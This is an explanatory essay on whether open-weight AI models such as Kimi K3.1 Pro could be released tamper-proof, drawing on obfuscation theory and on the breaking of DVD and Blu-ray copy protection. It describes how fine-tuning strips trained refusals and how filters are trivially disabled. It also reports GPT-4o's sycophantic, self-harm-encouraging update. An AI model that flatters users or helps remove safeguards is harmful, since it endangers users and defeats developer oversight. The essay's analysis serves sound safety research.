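# Program obfuscation and copy protection as precedents for tamper-proof AI models

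## What a tamper-proof released model would have to do

A tamper-proof AI model would be one that a developer could release in full, for anyone to run on their own machines, without enabling them to read its contents or remove its safety measures. Nobody has built one. People have wanted much the same thing for ordinary software for decades, and their experience with program obfuscation and copy protection bears on whether it is possible. Program obfuscation is a branch of cryptography that studies how to turn a program into a form that still runs but that nobody can understand. Copy protection consists of the locks that film studios, game publishers and console makers put on products that customers take home.

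### Weights, and who holds them

A stored language model is mostly a list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. To generate the next piece of text, a program combines the weights with numbers that represent the user's text, through many multiplications and additions. The program is fairly short, and nearly everything that makes one model better or more dangerous than another is in the weights.

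Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example of a large released model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. About 104 billion of them are used in any one step of a run, and the whole file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home.

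In October 2026 Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own apps and its API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the company's servers. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release. The release made Kimi an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its security situation changed completely in under two weeks.

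A customer of the server has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. The company can monitor use, limit how fast anyone sends requests, and revoke the accounts of people who misuse the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. The company can also withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

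Someone who has downloaded the weights has white-box access, which means they can read, run and change every part. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think this deters many casual users. Deleting them does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and the developer cannot push a fix to those copies.

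The two kinds of access overlap a little in practice. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (continue its training on a small set of new examples) on the company's own servers, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override the safety training of hosted models too. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access from models that no outsider can use, through apps, APIs and fine-tuning services, to downloadable weights and then weights with all the data and code. A tamper-proof release would add a step to this scale, in which users run the model on their own computers but learn no more about it than an API customer does.

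Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose almost exactly that. They compare the ideal to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works. Their motive is partly commercial, because each use would need a permission token from the model's owner, who could charge for it or withhold it on safety grounds.

### Three goals under one word

Here, a safeguard is anything built into a model to stop it from giving harmful help. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or they can try to leave the dangerous ability out. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for attacking such safeguards, calls the first kind refusal-based and the second ignorance-based. As an example of the second, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks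 before publishing the weights. A company's servers usually add filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call these filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has a copy of the model. Trained refusal is part of the weights, but fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo it.

Calling a model "tamper-proof" could mean that it meets any of three goals:

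- Nobody can find out what the weights contain.
- Nobody can remove the refusals.
- Nobody can adapt the model to uses its developer did not intend.

These goals are easy to confuse, and a method can meet one while missing the rest. If a model never learned some piece of dangerous chemistry, its developer can publish the weights in plain form, because on that subject they hold nothing to hide and need no refusal. But the model is still adaptable, so a user might teach it the chemistry or give it the missing documents through a search tool while it runs, a gap that Tse and colleagues note in safeguards of this type. If a model is instead sealed so well that nobody can read a single weight, its refusals might be impossible to remove. The user still chooses the prompts and builds the surrounding software, however, so a request that looks innocent on its own can still serve a harmful project.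 Much of the current research on tamper resistance aims only at the second goal, making refusals survive retraining when the weights are in plain view.

The goals also differ in how they affect honest users. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open weights include letting outsiders study a model for flaws, letting small developers fine-tune it for minority languages or medical note-taking, and letting hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines. Hidden weights would end much of the first benefit and a ban on adaptation would end the second, but the third would remain. A release that met all three goals would therefore be much less open than what people now call an open model.

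### Protection that leaves behaviour alone

Obfuscation suggests behaviour-preserving protection. The developer uses a procedure called an obfuscator to transform a program P into P′, then publishes P′. For every input x, P′(x) equals P(x), but the insides of P′ are meant to be useless to an attacker.

*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) uses a credit card number to show what obfuscation can and cannot hide. Suppose a programmer leaves the number in a comment, a line of text that has no effect when the program runs. A good obfuscator must hide it. But if the program prints the number whenever someone enters 0, no obfuscator can hide it, because printing the number is part of the behaviour that the obfuscator has to preserve. Likewise, a protected AI model will still produce any harmful output that a user could get from the original by asking in the right way.

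A simple construction, the gated model, captures what a developer would want to protect. Let M be a capable model with no safeguards, and let H be a check that looks at an input and decides whether to flag it. The gated model G is then

G(x) = refuse, if H(x) flags x; otherwise G(x) = M(x).

If G comes as readable code, an attacker can find and delete the line that calls H. This removes the check and leaves M with every capability intact.

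Cheng and colleagues point out that a naive version of their permission tokens, in which a program verifies a digital signature and then runs the model, fails because anyone with white-box access can cut out the verification. They conclude that the check has to be so entangled with the model's computation that removing it wrecks the model. Barak gives an older, similar example in which he goes on holiday and leaves a colleague a program that contains the key to all his email but decrypts only the messages about one project. If she can read the program's code, she can extract the key and decrypt the rest of his email.

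Ideal protection for G would mean that a person with the complete protected file could learn nothing more than they could by sending inputs to G on somebody else's server. Barak and six other researchers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof leaves open what is possible for particular programs or under weaker definitions of protection.

The gated model is a simplification. A model with trained refusal has no separate H, since the tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that do everything else. This makes refusal harder to remove than a line of code, but the developer still wants the user to get G and have no way to recover M. H also makes mistakes. If it misses a dangerous request in unusual wording, the published file will keep missing it, and the stronger the protection, the harder it is for anyone downstream to fix the flaw.

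### Proof against attack, or only resistant to it

In this field, "tamper-proof" means that no efficient attack defeats the protection, while "tamper-resistant" means only that the protection makes attacks harder. Barak makes this distinction for obfuscation by requiring that reverse engineering be "infeasible" and not merely "cumbersome". When Amit Sahai's group announced a new obfuscation method in 2013, he described earlier techniques as a "speed bump" that might delay an attacker by a few days, and the new one as an "iron wall" (UCLA Samueli, *Computer Scientists Develop ‘Mathematical Jigsaw Puzzles’ to Encrypt Software*).

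Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so practical methods can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. This seems right when the weights remain ordinary numbers that an attacker can keep training. It may not hold for weights in some cryptographic form that ordinary training cannot alter, and that possibility is the reason to consider obfuscation here.

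In cryptography, "efficient" is defined relative to a scheme's size setting, n, which might be the length of a key. An attacker is efficient if the number of steps they need grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which takes a millisecond at a billion steps a second. An attack that needs 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at the same speed. The restriction to efficient attackers is unavoidable. Cheng and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries could defeat any scheme of their type by reconstructing the model from its answers.

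Theorists also prefer to talk about circuits instead of programs. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits (0 or 1) and outputs one bit. Barak shows how to build gates from addition and multiplication, keeping only the remainder after division by 2. NOT a is then 1 + a, a AND b is ab, and a OR b is a + b + ab. These gates are enough for any computation on inputs of a fixed length, so a method that can protect additions and multiplications can in principle protect any such computation, including a language model. In practice, the circuit's size matters a great deal. If each of Kimi's 104 billion active parameters takes part in at least one multiplication, and a multiplication needs a few hundred gates, a single step of the model takes tens of trillions of gates.

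When an attack is infeasible, it is nearly always because it would require solving a hard problem, a mathematical task that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Factoring large numbers is the best-known example. Much of the work on obfuscation relies on another, learning with errors (LWE), which involves solving linear equations that are all slightly wrong.

A small example shows why errors matter. Suppose the secret numbers a and b are 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The published equations are 2a + b = 11 and a + 4b = 6. (The second is right because 3 + 20 is 23, which leaves 6.) School algebra recovers 3 and 5. If an error of 1 changes the first equation to 2a + b = 12, the same algebra gives 6 and 0 instead. An attacker can still find two unknowns by collecting a few more equations and testing all 289 possible pairs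 until one fits every equation to within 1. With 500 unknowns, there are more than 10⁶¹⁵ candidates to test. Faster methods exist, and real schemes use a larger modulus and a wider spread of errors to resist them. Barak notes that there is no known way to break LWE even with a quantum computer, which could factor large numbers.

A security proof then shows that anyone who could efficiently break the protection could also efficiently solve LWE. The difficulty of LWE is itself unproven. It is a hardness assumption, supported only by the failure of many capable people to find a fast method. That is still much stronger support than most commercial software protection has, since such protection is usually secure only because nobody has yet examined it closely enough to break it.

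### Two yardsticks

Cryptographic proofs, disc locks and safety training for language models are hard to compare directly, but two measures apply to all of them.

One question is how long a protection holds. For a disc or a console, that is measured in months or years on the market. For open-weight models, researchers tend to count the fine-tuning steps an attacker needs, and the results depend heavily on who runs the tests. Hossain and colleagues, citing a review by Casper and others, report that papers proposing a defence often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. Another question is what counts as a break. An attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests but destroys its general ability is not much of a threat. Hossain and colleagues require that the model comply with more harmful requests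 and also keep most of its general ability, which in their main experiments meant losing no more than 10% of its score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning.

The other measure is how much a break costs everyone else once one attacker has succeeded. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights up to organisations with resources like the developer's own, and they argue that sharing between tiers matters more than any single tier. A skilled team can remove the safeguards once and post the modified model for ordinary users to download. If removing the safeguards costs a million dollars and 100,000 people use the result, the cost is ten dollars per user, and the next person pays only for the download. A protection that would defeat 99.9% of attackers may therefore be worth very little if the remaining 0.1% are willing to share the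 modified model.

For now, the size of the largest open models offers some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to stay concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, and few people have a machine at home that can run a model of several terabytes. But the barrier is the price of hardware, so anyone who can afford to rent the machines can get past it.

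## 1996–2010: disc encryption with a key in every player

When DVDs went on sale in 1996, film studios already knew that one skilled attacker could supply everyone else. They wanted customers to be able to watch a disc but not copy it. So they encrypted the film, scrambling it so that only someone with a secret number, the key, could read it. But a player has to read the film to show it, so every player needed a key, and each customer had both the encrypted film and the means to decrypt it. A developer who published encrypted weights would be in much the same position, because a computer can't run a model without some way of using its weights.

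### The DVD lock

The DVD scheme was called the Content Scramble System, or CSS. Its designers kept the details secret until somebody anonymously posted source code for it to a mailing list. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, worked out from that code how a player opens a disc:

1. The player holds a small set of player keys. The disc holds 409 copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. The player picks a copy that matches one of its own keys and decrypts it.
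2. To check the result, the player uses it to decrypt another number on the disc. If the answer is the disc key itself, the key is right. If not, the player tries its next player key.
3. The disc key decrypts a title key.
4. The title key, mixed with a few unencrypted bytes from each 2,048-byte sector of the disc, decrypts that sector.

The keys were 40 bits long, which Stevenson attributes to US export rules on encryption. A computer could try all 1.1 trillion or so possible keys, and an attacker without a player key could use the check in step 2 to confirm a correct guess. A weakness in the cipher made the search much shorter. The cipher added together the outputs of two simple bit generators, so an attacker could guess the state of the smaller one and calculate the state of the other. This cut the work from 1.1 trillion steps to about 34 million. Stevenson's program found a disc key in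 under 18 seconds on an ordinary 450 MHz PC. Trying every key at the same rate would have taken about a week.

By then a simpler attack had already broken CSS. The body that licensed CSS would not license a player for the Linux operating system, so Linux users had no lawful way to watch DVDs on their computers. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment*, an article on a University of California, San Diego site, describes this as the original motive for breaking CSS. In late October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. He and his anonymous collaborators had a key from a software player made by Xing, which had not hidden it properly. Leaving the Xing copy of the disc key off future DVDs would have achieved little, because Stevenson showed that anyone with one working player key could search for the others.

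Better engineers could have avoided the short keys, the weak cipher and Xing's carelessness. But Schneier argued in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999) that even triple-DES, a far stronger cipher, would not have saved the scheme. However good the cipher, a software player has to put the key and the decrypted film in the memory of a computer that the customer controls.

### AACS and keys that could be withdrawn

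The next scheme, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs from 2006. It comes close to a controlled test of Schneier's point, because its designers replaced the homemade cipher but still put the keys in the players. The new cipher was AES, a public standard, with 128-bit keys, which made guessing hopeless. In case keys leaked, the designers also made it possible to revoke one player's keys without disabling anyone else's.

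Under AACS, each player has its own set of device keys. A disc carries a header, the media key block, which contains several encrypted copies of the same media key (Jin and Lotspiech, 2007). A player that can decrypt any one of these copies can use the media key to decrypt the film. To revoke a player, the studio writes the header of its next disc so that the player can't decrypt any of the copies.

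*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes a much more compact way to do this than encrypting the media key separately for every player that has not been revoked. With two billion players and 16 bytes per entry, separate encryption would require a 34-gigabyte header, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold.

For example, eight players can be arranged as the leaves of a tree. The root covers all eight, and below it are two groups of four, then four pairs, then the single players. The licensing body picks a random secret for the root, then derives the secret for each lower point from the one directly above it, using a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The secret at player 3's leaf gives the key for "everyone except 3", which all the other players must be able to calculate and player 3 must not.

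Player 3 therefore receives the secrets of the points just off its own path to the root, which are the pair {1, 2}, player {4} and the group {5, 6, 7, 8}. It can work down from these to the secret of every leaf except its own. Revoking player 3 takes one header entry, encrypted with the "everyone except 3" key. To revoke player 6 as well, the studio uses two entries, one for "1 to 4 except 3" and one for "5 to 8 except 6". This requires separate secrets for the smaller groups, which bring each player's total to seven keys.

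In general, with N players, each one stores

½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1

keys, and a header that revokes r players needs at most 2r − 1 entries. Speakers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave these figures in a 2007 talk at a Chaos Computer Club event, though they weren't certain that AACS followed the published scheme exactly. For two billion players the formula gives 497 keys each, or about 8 kilobytes. Revoking a thousand players would take at most 1,999 entries. As mathematics, this is very good.

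The licensing body also has to know which player to revoke. Suppose an attacker keeps the stolen device keys secret and runs a website that unlocks disc headers for visitors. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* and its companion posts on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker describe the planned answer, called traitor tracing. The licensing body makes a fake header that only half of all possible players could open, submits it and sees whether the site unlocks it. Each test halves the number of suspects, so about 31 tests would single out one player among two billion. Tracing is harder in practice, because the site's owner might combine keys from several players, pretend to fail or serve only friends.

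A second method targeted attackers who shared only the decrypted film. A disc could hold several versions of some moments in the film, such as shots from slightly different camera angles, and a player's keys would determine which versions it could show. The versions in a pirated copy would then help identify the player it came from. But Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) reported that, as of February 2007, the researchers had seen no disc that used this feature.

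### How long each round held

Attackers bypassed AES by running software players on their own PCs and searching memory for keys. In December 2006 someone using the name muslix64 released a program that could decrypt an HD DVD if the user supplied its title key, and websites soon began collecting title keys for individual films. In February 2007 Arnezami, a member of the Doom9 forum, extracted a processing key, one of the keys that players derive from their device keys to open a header. This key opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market.

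The damage was partly avoidable. Every disc listed the same 512 processing keys, and any one of them was enough to decrypt it. If the studios had varied the set from disc to disc, as AACS allowed, attackers would have needed many keys to do the same damage. The licensing body also learned very little about the source of the leak, since about one player in 512 could have produced that key.

The licensing body revoked the keys of the affected software players in April 2007, and their makers issued updates. Discs with the new header were due in shops on May 22, but several days earlier SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its product to copy them. The company had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the known keys stopped working.

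| Header version | First discs | Broken | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 18, 2006 | February 13, 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | none |
| 7 | April 6, 2008 | April 11, 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | August 26, 2008 | August 26, 2008 | less than a day |
| 9 | about September 3, 2008 | March 20, 2009 | about 6½ months |
| 12 | October 9, 2008 | April 6, 2009 | 6 months |

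The dates for versions 9 and 12 come from hobbyists on Doom9, so SlySoft's paying customers may have had a shorter wait. Even six months is little protection from such an elaborate system.

The licensing body was slow to revoke keys because its contracts gave player manufacturers 90 days' notice, and factories then had to press and ship new discs. Freedom to Tinker guessed that attackers would need weeks to crack a new player, while the licensing body would need months to respond. If those times were three weeks and thirteen weeks, new discs would be safe for three weeks out of every sixteen, and an attacker with a few spare keys could eliminate even that safe period.

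Revocation could backfire. An attacker who secretly uses a player's keys to release a few films a week has a reason to keep the keys private. Once the licensing body revokes them, the attacker loses that reason and might publish them, which would let anyone decrypt every older disc that the player could read. The licensing body might therefore do better to tolerate a slow leak, and an attacker who understands this can release films just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

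### What revocation could do for downloaded weights

Lotspiech, one of the inventors of the tree scheme, calls a disc player a "stateless" receiver. The player is often offline and keeps no record of earlier messages, so it works only from its built-in keys and the disc in the tray. A studio can therefore exclude a leaked key only by leaving it out of the header of the next disc. The leaked key will always open discs already sold, because their headers don't change.

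If a developer encrypted a model so that only approved programs could run it, and a key leaked, the developer could exclude that key from later models, much as a studio can exclude one from later discs. Everyone who had downloaded the current model could still use the key on it. Such limited protection is still useful to a studio, because it always has new films to sell and even a few weeks' protection for each is worth something. It is much less useful against misuse of AI, because a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after its successor comes out.

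A developer could instead make the user's computer request permission from a server for each session, as Cheng and colleagues propose with their tokens. The developer could then block old copies too by refusing permission. But if the weights are decrypted in memory on a computer the user controls, the user can copy them during a single permitted session, which is roughly what happened to the disc keys.

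### One break serves everyone

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues) gave a general argument for why such schemes fail. They assumed that some users will always get a popular work in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link users to one another. Under these assumptions, a single copyable version is enough for the work to spread.

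They call a scheme vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" if an attack on one player works on all the others, and CSS is their prime example. A stronger scheme forces attackers to start again with each player. This slows attacks on players but does little to protect the film, because anyone who breaks one player can release an unprotected copy to everyone.

The argument depends on how well people can share. Biddle and colleagues write that even sophisticated protection is useless if copies reach everyone instantly, but even weak protection works well if people share only within small isolated groups. In 2002 films were still large enough that only determined people downloaded them. Size is less of an obstacle for models now. At 100 megabits a second, the 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 31 hours to download. And if users already have the encrypted weights, they need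 only the key, which in Arnezami's case was 16 bytes long.

Biddle and colleagues expected the law to slow file sharing. Lawsuits had effectively closed Napster, the first big music-sharing service, by targeting its central index. Most of the files on its successor, Gnutella, came from a small fraction of users, whom lawyers could also find. They thought goods sold to companies were safer because companies mostly try to stay legal. Many businesses would probably keep using the official version of an AI model for the same reason, but the law is less likely to deter people who want a model to commit a crime.

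They also point out that protection makes a product worse for paying customers. A locked song can be used in fewer ways than a pirated one, so stronger locks can drive customers away. A model sealed against fine-tuning would have the same drawback, and many people with no harmful purpose would want an unsealed copy.

Even perfect encryption can't stop someone from recording what a player shows, a gap engineers call the analog hole. Biddle and colleagues note that people could record and share cable or satellite television programmes using a video-capture card that cost about $100. In 2006 people found that the Print Screen function in Windows could perfectly copy any frame from some HD DVD and Blu-ray software players. The makers fixed that, but they couldn't stop anyone from filming the screen. The counterpart for language models is distillation, training a new model on the outputs of another,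 though this only approximates the original model, while a recording captures the whole film.

### The law against picking the lock

Studios had asked for legal help before any of these locks failed. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, with some exemptions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary. The act also bans distributing tools for bypassing them. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting DeCSS and linking to copies of it, and an appeals court upheld the order the next year. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but its courts acquitted him twice in 2003.

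DeCSS stayed available after the rulings. People put the code on websites and even on T-shirts. When the AACS licensing body demanded in 2007 that websites remove Arnezami's key, users of the news site Digg reposted it so persistently that the site gave up deleting it. The law works better against businesses that can be found and have something to lose. That makes it useful for protecting sales, but much less useful when a few determined people can do the harm.

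It is unclear in 2026 whether section 1201 would cover a lock on model weights. The section protects copyrighted works, and a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that such works need a human author, according to Giella (2026), *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*. Automated training produces the weights, so they may not qualify, although the software around them might. Today's open weights have no lock. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, think that stripping the safeguards from Meta's Llama models plausibly breaches Meta's licence, which is a separate legal problem. Safety researchers have more reason to worry about section 1201. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*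 (2024). An official told Law360, in *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, that an exemption would not have solved the difficulties the researchers described, and that the office was not judging the research itself. The next round of exemptions is under way, with first comments due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

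## 2001–2020: the proof that no general black-box obfuscator exists

Disc encryption failed because every player contained a key that its owner could extract. Obfuscation might have solved this by mixing the key into the player's code so thoroughly that nobody could separate the two, even with the whole program in hand. This seemed plausible because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do without running it, and most programmers know how hard it is to read someone else's code. But in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001, full version 2012), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that some programs cannot be protected by any obfuscator.

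### What an obfuscator would have to do

The seven researchers began with a definition. A virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator turns any program P into a program P′ that meets three conditions:

- P′ gives the same output as P on every input.
- P′ is at most polynomially larger and slower than P, so the growth is limited to some fixed power.
- Whatever an efficient attacker can learn from the code of P′, somebody could also learn efficiently from black-box access to P.

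Without the size limit, an obfuscator could publish a table of P's output for every possible input, which would reveal only P's behaviour. For 128-bit inputs, the table would be useless because it would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rows.

The security condition needs more care. Take any efficient attacker A, who reads P′ and answers some yes-or-no question about P with 1 or 0. The question might be whether the first bit of a hidden key is 1. The definition requires a simulator S, an efficient algorithm that matches A's answers without seeing any code. S knows the size of P, written |P|, and can send inputs to P and see the outputs. For every program P,

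|Pr[A(P′) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ(|P|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|P|)

Pr is probability, and Sᴾ is S with black-box access to P. The gap ε must be negligible, meaning that as the program's size n grows, ε shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. Different attackers can have different simulators, but each simulator must work for every program.

The definition covers only attackers who output a single bit. Without that limit, an attacker could output P′, a working copy of the program, and for most interesting programs no simulator could match that. Barak and colleagues wanted to show that even the weakest sensible definition is unachievable, because that rules out the stronger ones too.

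### Programs with nothing to hide

The 2014 blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* raises the problem of what it would mean, under any such definition, to obfuscate a program that people can reconstruct just by sending it inputs.

Suppose a program computes ax + b modulo 17, where a and b are secret. The input 0 gives b, and the input 1 gives a + b. After these two queries, anyone can write a program that behaves identically. This makes the program trivial to obfuscate. The obfuscator can make the same two queries and publish a new program written from the answers, which reveals nothing that a user could not have learned by querying the original. Barak and colleagues point out that the same method works for every function that someone can learn exactly and efficiently from queries, even under the strongest definitions of obfuscation.

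Distillation does not put language models in this class, because it copies a model only approximately. For their impossibility proof, Barak and colleagues needed the opposite kind of program, one with a secret that no feasible number of queries would uncover.

### Two programs and a secret

The proof starts with two programs that share two random secrets, α and β. Each secret is a string of k bits.

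- C returns β if its input is α, and a string of k zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input. It runs that program on α, then returns 1 if the result is β and 0 if it is anything else.

In a toy case with k = 3, let α be 101 and β be 011. C returns 011 on the input 101 and 000 on the other seven inputs. An obfuscator turns C into C′ and D into D′, and an attacker gets both files. The attacker gives the code of C′ to D′ as input, without needing to understand either program. D′ runs C′ on 101, gets 011 and returns 1.

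If the attacker instead receives Z′, the obfuscated version of a program Z that returns 000 on every input, the same procedure makes D′ return 0. So the attacker can always tell whether the first program contains a secret. This works for any obfuscator, because it relies only on C′ and D′ behaving as C and D do, which is the first condition in the definition.

Someone with black-box access has to guess α or β. With three bits they can try all eight inputs, but realistic secrets are longer. If k is 128, a query to C has one chance in 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, of hitting α. Any program they submit to D has the same chance of outputting the random β when run on α. At a billion queries a second for a year, the total chance of getting anything but zeros is about one in 10²².

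An attacker who has the code always answers 1 when the first program is C. When it is Z, the attacker answers 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A simulator would have to reproduce this difference, answering 1 almost always for C and almost never for Z. But it gets the same replies in both cases, apart from that one chance in 10²², so it cannot do this. No simulator therefore exists for this attacker, and the obfuscator fails the definition.

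Barak and colleagues trace the result to the difference between a function and a program that computes it. A program is a short text that other programs can take as input. A user with only query access never has such a text, however many answers they collect.

### From two programs to one circuit

The definition concerns a single program, so the proof next combines the two programs into one. *Advanced Topics in Cryptography*, a set of lecture notes from the Weizmann Institute, gives the whole proof in this order, first for two programs, then for one program, then for circuits.

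A single program F can combine C and D by taking an extra bit at the start of its input. F behaves like C if the bit is 0 and like D if it is 1. An attacker who has the obfuscated program F′ makes two copies, fixes the extra bit at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and gives the first copy's code to the second as input. Black-box access to F is equivalent to black-box access to C and D separately, so the earlier argument still applies.

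D might receive a program that never stops, so D has to stop running it after a set number of steps. The definition limits how much obfuscation can slow a program down, which guarantees that some polynomial number of steps is enough for C′ to finish.

The proof is harder for circuits because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, while an ordinary program accepts inputs of any length. The two halves of F′ are copies of one circuit, so they are the same size. Since a circuit is larger than its own input, the description of the first half is too long to be given to the second as input.

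Barak and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker feed in the circuit one gate at a time. They replaced D with a circuit that contains a secret encryption key and offers three functions:

1. Given a number i, it returns the i-th bit of α in encrypted form.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, such as AND or OR, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns the result in encrypted form.
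3. Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns α if they spell β. Otherwise it returns zeros.

The attacker asks for the encrypted bits of α, then evaluates C′ on them, calling the second function once per gate. This produces an encryption of β, the output of C′ on α, without showing the attacker any decrypted bits. The third function then returns α itself. If k is 128 and C′ has a million gates, the attack takes 128 + 1,000,000 + 1 queries, which a computer can make quickly.

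A user without the code can obtain the encrypted bits of α and do any arithmetic on them, but can't run C on them without a list of C's gates. They have C only as a sealed program that accepts plain bits, and they don't know the plain bits of α. The second function decrypts internally but returns every result in encrypted form. Barak and colleagues prove that a suitable encryption scheme stays secure even when an attacker can use such a function.

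This version assumes that secure encryption exists, which requires one-way functions. These are functions that are infeasible to reverse, like those used in the AACS key tree. Nobody has proved that any exist. But the proof doesn't need this assumption to rule out efficient obfuscators, because a working one would itself provide a one-way function. That function would obfuscate a program that returns a secret bit b on the input α and 0 on every other input. Anyone who could reverse the obfuscation would learn b, which the obfuscator is supposed to hide. So if efficient VBB obfuscators existed, one-way functions would too, and then the proof would show that the obfuscators don't exist.

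Barak and colleagues go further and build a program whose complete source code an attacker can recover from any circuit with the same behaviour. They add a third part that returns the code of the modified D when given α. Because the attack works on every such circuit, an obfuscator would fail even if it had unlimited computing time or were designed for these programs alone.

### Useful programs with the same flaw

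C and D have no practical purpose, but Barak and colleagues extend the result to some useful programs by attaching their construction to them. For example, they start with a secure digital signature scheme, in which a secret key lets its owner sign messages. They alter the signing program so that each signature also comes with the output of an unobfuscatable program on the same message, and with the signing key, masked by a secret that an attacker can recover only from the unobfuscatable program's code.

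Someone who sees only signatures, however many, learns nothing useful from the extras, so the scheme remains secure. But anyone who has a program that produces these signatures, however scrambled, can recover the mask and then the key. Barak and colleagues do the same for encryption. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman had suggested that scrambling an encryption program might produce a public key. Public-key encryption exists, but no general obfuscator can produce it from every private-key scheme.

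The construction also limits a vendor's ability to trace copies of a program by hiding a mark in each buyer's copy, as the AACS designers planned to do with films. No marking method that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged can work for every program, because a buyer of an unobfuscatable program can reconstruct the unmarked original.

### Relaxing the conditions

Suppose an obfuscator is allowed a few mistakes, so that on any given input P′ differs from P with small probability ε over the obfuscator's random choices. The attack above could then fail, because the attacker's queries depend on the wiring of C′, and a malicious obfuscator could predict a query and put an error there.

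Barak and colleagues prevent this by changing the program so that the attacker can swap each encrypted bit for a fresh random encryption of the same bit. The obfuscator then can't predict anything about the query except its two underlying bits and the type of gate. These have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 64ε per gate. With a million gates and an ε of one in ten billion, the attack still succeeds more than 99% of the time. The proof does not cover a weaker requirement, under which P′ only has to be right on most inputs of some typical kind and can be consistently wrong on the rest.

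Real attackers often have side information, such as other messages from the same system. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai argued that most programs of interest are unlikely to be obfuscatable against these stronger attackers. Their results cover pseudo-entropic functions, whose outputs on some set of inputs look so random that no small program found through queries could reproduce them. Many standard encryption and signature programs compute such functions, so the results apply to much more than specially built examples.

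Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) strengthened this result in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*. They consider a secret bit encrypted so that reading it requires a small circuit that gives the right outputs on a certain list of inputs. Someone with the obfuscated program has such a circuit and can read the bit, while someone with only black-box access can collect all the right outputs but can't compress them into a small enough circuit. The obfuscated program therefore reveals something that queries would not.

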